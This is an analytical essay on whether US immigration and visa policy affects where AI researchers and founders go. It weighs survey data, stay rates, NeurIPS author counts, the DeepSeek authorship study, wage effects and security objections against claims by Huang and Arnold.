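The House of Representatives passed a start-up visa in 2022, but Congress dropped it from the final law, and the United States still has no such visa. The nearest substitute is the Department of Homeland Security's *International Entrepreneur Rule* (2017), which lets officials admit selected founders temporarily through parole, a discretionary permission to enter without a visa. A founder could originally qualify with $250,000 from established American investors. The threshold rises automatically, most recently under USCIS's *International Entrepreneur Program*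 (2024).

Huang and Arnold write that the first Trump administration effectively blocked the International Entrepreneur Rule in July 2017, but this was out of date by 2020. A federal court struck down the delay in December 2017, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS delays International Entrepreneur Rule*, and the government had to start accepting applications in 2018. It then proposed to repeal the rule, which deterred nearly all potential applicants. Only a handful of founders applied, according to the National Immigration Forum's *Fact Sheet*, before the Biden administration withdrew the proposal in May 2021.

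Even with that threat gone, few people applied. Biz Legal Services' *USCIS updates entrepreneur visa program* (2024) reported that the government received 94 applications from fiscal 2021 to mid-2024. It approved 26 and denied 28, applicants withdrew 19, and 21 were still pending. There was no backlog, so slow processing doesn't explain the low numbers. The insecurity of parole may have deterred founders, since it does not lead to a green card and a new administration can stop granting it.

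A proper visa would fix that, so the low uptake of parole isn't a reason to reject the recommendation. The British system also lets endorsers collect their fee even when they choose badly. Requiring founders to raise money from established investors might work better, because investors lose money on bad choices.

The number of people on founder visas is a poor measure of how well a country attracts founders. Huang and Arnold report that immigrants in the United States are twice as likely as native-born citizens to start businesses, although the country has never had a founder visa. Many founders first come to study or to work for someone else. The useful reform for them is to let them leave a job and start a company without losing the right to stay.

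## Does immigration policy change where AI talent goes?

Huang and Arnold argue that the United States will lose AI talent if it keeps its restrictive rules while competitors relax theirs. This is an inference, since they didn't measure the effects of the rules.

The 2019 CSET study led by Zwetsloot explains why the losses might come late. American dominance in science and technology had long made up for a poor immigration system, but the US share of funding deals for AI startups fell from more than 70 percent in 2013 to 40 percent in 2018. Some evidence is now available to test the prediction.

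### What researchers said in 2019 and 2020

For *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences. They contacted 3,030 researchers in September and October 2019, and 524 (17 percent) completed the survey.

The researchers were asked which countries they had more than a 25 percent chance of moving to within three years, and they could pick several. Among those not already living in the country in question, 58 percent picked the United States, 35 percent picked the UK, and 28 percent picked Canada. Only 22 percent of the whole sample neither lived in the United States nor picked it.

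The United States was by far the most popular destination, yet researchers there complained most about visas. About 69 percent of them said that immigration problems facing foreign researchers and students seriously hindered good AI research in the country, compared with 44 percent in the UK and 29 percent in Canada. The Canadian figure is rough because only 22 respondents lived there.

The reasons people gave for moving help explain this. Professional opportunities mattered to 91 percent, and the destination's immigration rules mattered to just under half. About a quarter said that immigration difficulties where they already lived were a reason to leave.

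A 25 percent chance of moving is a low threshold, and many of these people surely stayed where they were. A bigger weakness is that only 21 respondents lived in China, too few to tell us much about whether young researchers there wanted to leave, which later proved very important.

IFP mistakenly credited CSET's own survey, *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, to Huang and Arnold. CSET wrote to 2,325 recent graduates of the top 20 American PhD programs in AI and got 254 responses. Among those who had left the United States, 60 percent called job opportunities abroad extremely relevant to their decision, 57 percent said the same about family, and 33 percent said the same about the US immigration system.

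The 33 percent probably represents a few dozen people at most, since most graduates stay. It also leaves out anyone who never came, such as a student who chose Toronto over Stanford because of the visa rules, so it can't measure all the talent lost because of them.

Among non-citizens working in the United States, 60 percent reported significant difficulties with the immigration system, compared with 12 percent of non-citizens working elsewhere. Of those who had difficulties, 77 percent said the trouble made them more likely to leave. But non-citizens working in the United States thought they were unlikely to move, and 74 percent planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship.

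### Who stayed, and who never came

CSET found in 2019 that most international AI graduates stay in the United States, usually for at least five years, which fits those answers. The stay rate was above 90 percent for Indians and Chinese, who face the longest green card lines, and about 75 percent for Europeans, who mostly face none.

Europeans were more likely to leave than Indians and Chinese, even though Indians and Chinese waited longer for green cards. Other things clearly mattered more than the waits, and Europeans probably had better jobs to go home to. The waits may still have pushed out some Indians and Chinese.

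Visa rules seem to have had a larger effect on the kind of US employer graduates joined. Among graduates who entered the private sector, more than 40 percent of Americans joined small companies, compared with fewer than 20 percent of international graduates. CSET attributes much of this gap to the cost and slowness of visa sponsorship.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked up 100 researchers with undergraduate degrees from Chinese universities who had papers at NeurIPS 2019 and were then studying or working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones, and 3 were elsewhere.

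This is strong evidence that the United States kept the people it had, because those six years included the pandemic, long visa delays and a series of prosecutions of Chinese scientists. However, Sheehan and Zhuang classified institutions by headquarters location, so a researcher at an American company's lab in Beijing could count as having stayed.

The ten who went to China included Yang Zhilin, who founded the AI company Moonshot. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), when Yang finished a PhD at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, Apple was interested and postdoctoral places were open at Stanford and MIT. Yang's supervisor recalled that Yang would have regretted not trying to start a company. The United States had no founder visa, but nothing in the supervisor's account suggests that one would have changed Yang's mind.

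Fewer Chinese researchers were coming in the first place. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 40 percent of the total, and compared them with a smaller sample from 2022. They counted the country of a person's first degree as the country of origin.

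| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China, among those with a first degree from China | 57% | 69% |

A country's share can fall without anyone leaving, so this may not be the loss that Huang and Arnold predicted. The United States still had 2,145 more authors in the sample than it had educated as undergraduates, while China had 1,729 fewer.

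The table also allows a rough estimate of how much visas could explain. Chinese graduates working in China made up about 26 percent of all authors in 2022 (57 percent of 46 percent) and about 39 percent in 2025. If the share of Chinese graduates working in China had stayed at 57 percent, the 2025 figure would have been about 32 percent. So roughly half of the increase came from China producing a larger share of the field's researchers, which has little to do with American visas, and the other half came from a larger share of those graduates working in China.

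Ma and Yang offer two likely reasons for that second half: jobs are easier to find in China's booming AI industry, and the United States has made entry harder, particularly for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering. They cite a 2020 presidential proclamation that bars some of those students, but they don't separate the effect of entry restrictions from that of jobs in China. Ma also told reporters that China had built a "formidable" AI industry, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

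Evidence from Europe casts doubt on the idea that easier immigration rules are enough to attract AI talent. France and the UK had reformed their systems by 2020, yet the Carnegie Endowment figures show Europe as only slightly more attractive to top researchers in 2025 than in 2022, and weaker on other measures. Figures for all of Europe are only a rough guide to these two countries, but there is no sign of a large shift toward them.

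The American measures of 2025 and 2026 are too recent to show up here. Many of the researchers chose where to study or work years earlier, as IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) points out. Counting conference papers also leaves out people at companies that publish little, a serious gap because some of the most important AI work is secret.

### When a rule changes

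To find the effect of a visa rule, researchers need to compare similar people or companies that the rule treated differently. Two studies do this well, though both cover skilled workers or scientists in general.

Kahn and MacGarvie (2020), in *The Impact of Permanent Residency Delays for STEM PhDs*, studied foreigners who earned American doctorates in science and engineering. The per-country cap on green cards created long waits for Chinese and Indian graduates in some years but not others, while graduates from most other countries were unaffected. Each extra year of delay lowered the share of Chinese graduates who stayed by 2.4 percentage points. Among Indian graduates facing a wait of at least five and a half years, the share who stayed was 8.9 points lower.

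If 10 percent of Indian graduates would have left anyway, an 8.9-point drop in the share who stay would nearly double the number leaving, but about four in five would still stay. The waits would therefore drive away many graduates, but they would not be the main factor in where people live. AI graduates may respond less than this, because American companies compete hard to hire them, or more, because they have better offers abroad.

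*How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Britta Glennon, 2024) looks at companies instead. The annual H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, which hurt companies that relied on the visa much more than those that didn't. Glennon compared how the two groups' foreign offices grew. As a second test, Glennon used the H-1B lotteries of 2007 and 2008, which randomly determined which companies got their workers.

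For every H-1B worker they could not get, American multinationals hired about 0.4 people abroad, and the most international of them hired about 0.9. The new jobs were mostly in India and China, which already had many skilled workers, and in Canada, which was close and where visas were easy to get.

If the same pattern holds in AI, a cap moves some of the work abroad even when the company stays American. But Glennon counted jobs and did not follow the people who lost the lottery. Many of those hired in Bangalore or Vancouver would have been different people. A start-up whose only office is in San Francisco also cannot shift work abroad in this way.

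These are better evidence for Huang and Arnold's inference than their own charts, but they support a weaker version of it: that restrictive rules cause the United States to lose some people and jobs at the margin.

### China's recruitment of foreigners

China has tried to attract foreign scientists with the kind of policies Huang and Arnold recommend. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young science and technology graduates, who do not need a Chinese employer to sponsor them. It also offers generous research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

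The same article, first published in The New York Times, says that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had "made the opposite journey". IANS repeated the figure as though it measured how many researchers moved from one country to the other.

The figure, from the Carnegie Endowment study, compares two groups of NeurIPS 2025 authors: people with Chinese first degrees who worked in the United States, and people with American first degrees who worked in China. It is a headcount, so it includes people who moved 20 years ago. It also misses most returnees. Someone like Yang Zhilin, with a first degree from Beijing, an American PhD and a job in China, belongs to neither group.

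The ratio also depends on how many people each country educates. The sample had more than four times as many authors with Chinese first degrees as with American ones. Adjusted for that difference, authors with Chinese first degrees were about seven times as likely to work in the United States as those with American first degrees were to work in China, which is still a large imbalance but much less than 30 to one. The unadjusted ratio was 46 to one in 2022, so the gap is narrowing.

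None of this tests the K visa, because researchers had already submitted their papers for the 2025 conference when it took effect. China has attracted some prominent people since, and South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel Prize winner. But its ten scientists come from many fields, and several have Chinese names and may be returning home.

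### DeepSeek and training at home

China may not need much foreign AI talent. In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, updated their study of the people behind DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models surprised American rivals in early 2025. They traced the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could find, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

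No American visa rule could have kept those 145 people in the United States, since they had never worked or studied there. A more welcoming system might have attracted some of them as students, but the study can't show how many.

The most important researchers had more foreign experience. Only 10 of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had worked solely at Chinese institutions. The 80 authors who had ever had an American affiliation were also the most cited group. Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, the first version of the study, found that 63 percent of those with American ties had spent just one year in the country.

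Johnston and Zegart also report that 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and conclude that the United States has a problem keeping people. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because they started from a list of people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, so most of them were in China. Someone who finished a PhD at Stanford and joined Google would not have been on the list. To measure how many people leave, it is better to start with people in the United States and see where they go. Sheehan and Zhuang did this and found that 87 of 100 had stayed.

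### Is there a shortage, and do visas lower wages?

Critics of high-skilled immigration argue that employers claim a shortage when they don't want to pay more. In 2019, CSET expected demand for AI workers to far exceed supply for the foreseeable future. White House economists were more cautious in their *AI Talent Report* (2025), writing that, as far as they could assess, demand appeared to be growing faster than the supply of graduates from American colleges.

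That isn't strong evidence of a shortage in late 2026, but the case for admitting leading researchers doesn't depend on a shortage. The country gains when a lab hires someone who will improve its models, even if every vacancy has plenty of applicants. The critics' argument is stronger for ordinary programming jobs, where one qualified worker can more easily replace another.

They are also partly right about wages. Bound, Khanna and Morales (2017), in *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the U.S.*, modeled the American economy in the 1990s. They estimated that without immigration, computer scientists' wages would have been 2.6 to 5.1 percent higher in 2001, and 6.1 to 10.8 percent more Americans would have worked in the field. Other Americans gained from cheaper technology and more demand for workers whose skills complemented the immigrants'.

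Studies of the H-1B lottery disagree about how winning visas affects a company's other workers. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) found that companies winning extra visas employed fewer other workers than they otherwise would have. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) used the 2007 lottery and found no net loss of jobs for American-born graduates at winning companies, which grew and were more likely to survive.

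This evidence covers skilled workers in general, and much of it is about computing before modern AI. The harm to Americans is probably smaller at the top of the field, where two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programs were from abroad in 2019 and the number of American students had not grown since 1990. Still, a visa program that benefits the country can lower some people's pay, and Huang and Arnold's comparison of rules provides no way to weigh that benefit against the lower pay.

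### The security objection

Admitting foreign researchers also gives foreign governments more chances to steal technology. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Even without theft, researchers who return to China take their knowledge with them, and some have helped build DeepSeek and Moonshot.

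Few AI PhDs left the United States, and less than 20 percent of those who did went to China, according to CSET's 2019 data. This eases concern about a general loss of skills but not about espionage, because one person with access to a lab's most valuable secrets could do great damage.

Broad restrictions also have drawbacks. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of their argument, Zegart and Johnston warn that limits on Chinese students could speed up China's own training of researchers and reduce American influence. The higher share now staying in China fits that warning, but better jobs there could also explain it. Suspicion can drive people away too. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the high-profile cases against Chinese researchers collapsed, and that in a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt the government had racially profiled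 them.

The security case is strongest for controlling access to particular labs and secrets, regardless of the staff's nationality. It is much weaker for keeping out thousands of students, most of whom would have stayed to work for American employers.

### Do pay, computing and colleagues matter more?

Surveys suggest that professional opportunities matter much more to researchers than immigration rules do, and most researchers in the United States stayed despite the rules. Sheehan and Zhuang add that the country has a major advantage in the advanced chips used to train AI, which Canada cannot offset with work permits.

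But researchers can only take jobs in countries that let them in. Someone who loses the H-1B lottery may have to leave a well-paid job with excellent colleagues, even if they want to stay. Governments can also change visa rules far faster than they can build a technology industry like Silicon Valley's. Visas are therefore one of the easier things for the United States to fix, since it already has the jobs, though looser visa rules will not do much on their own for a country that lacks them.
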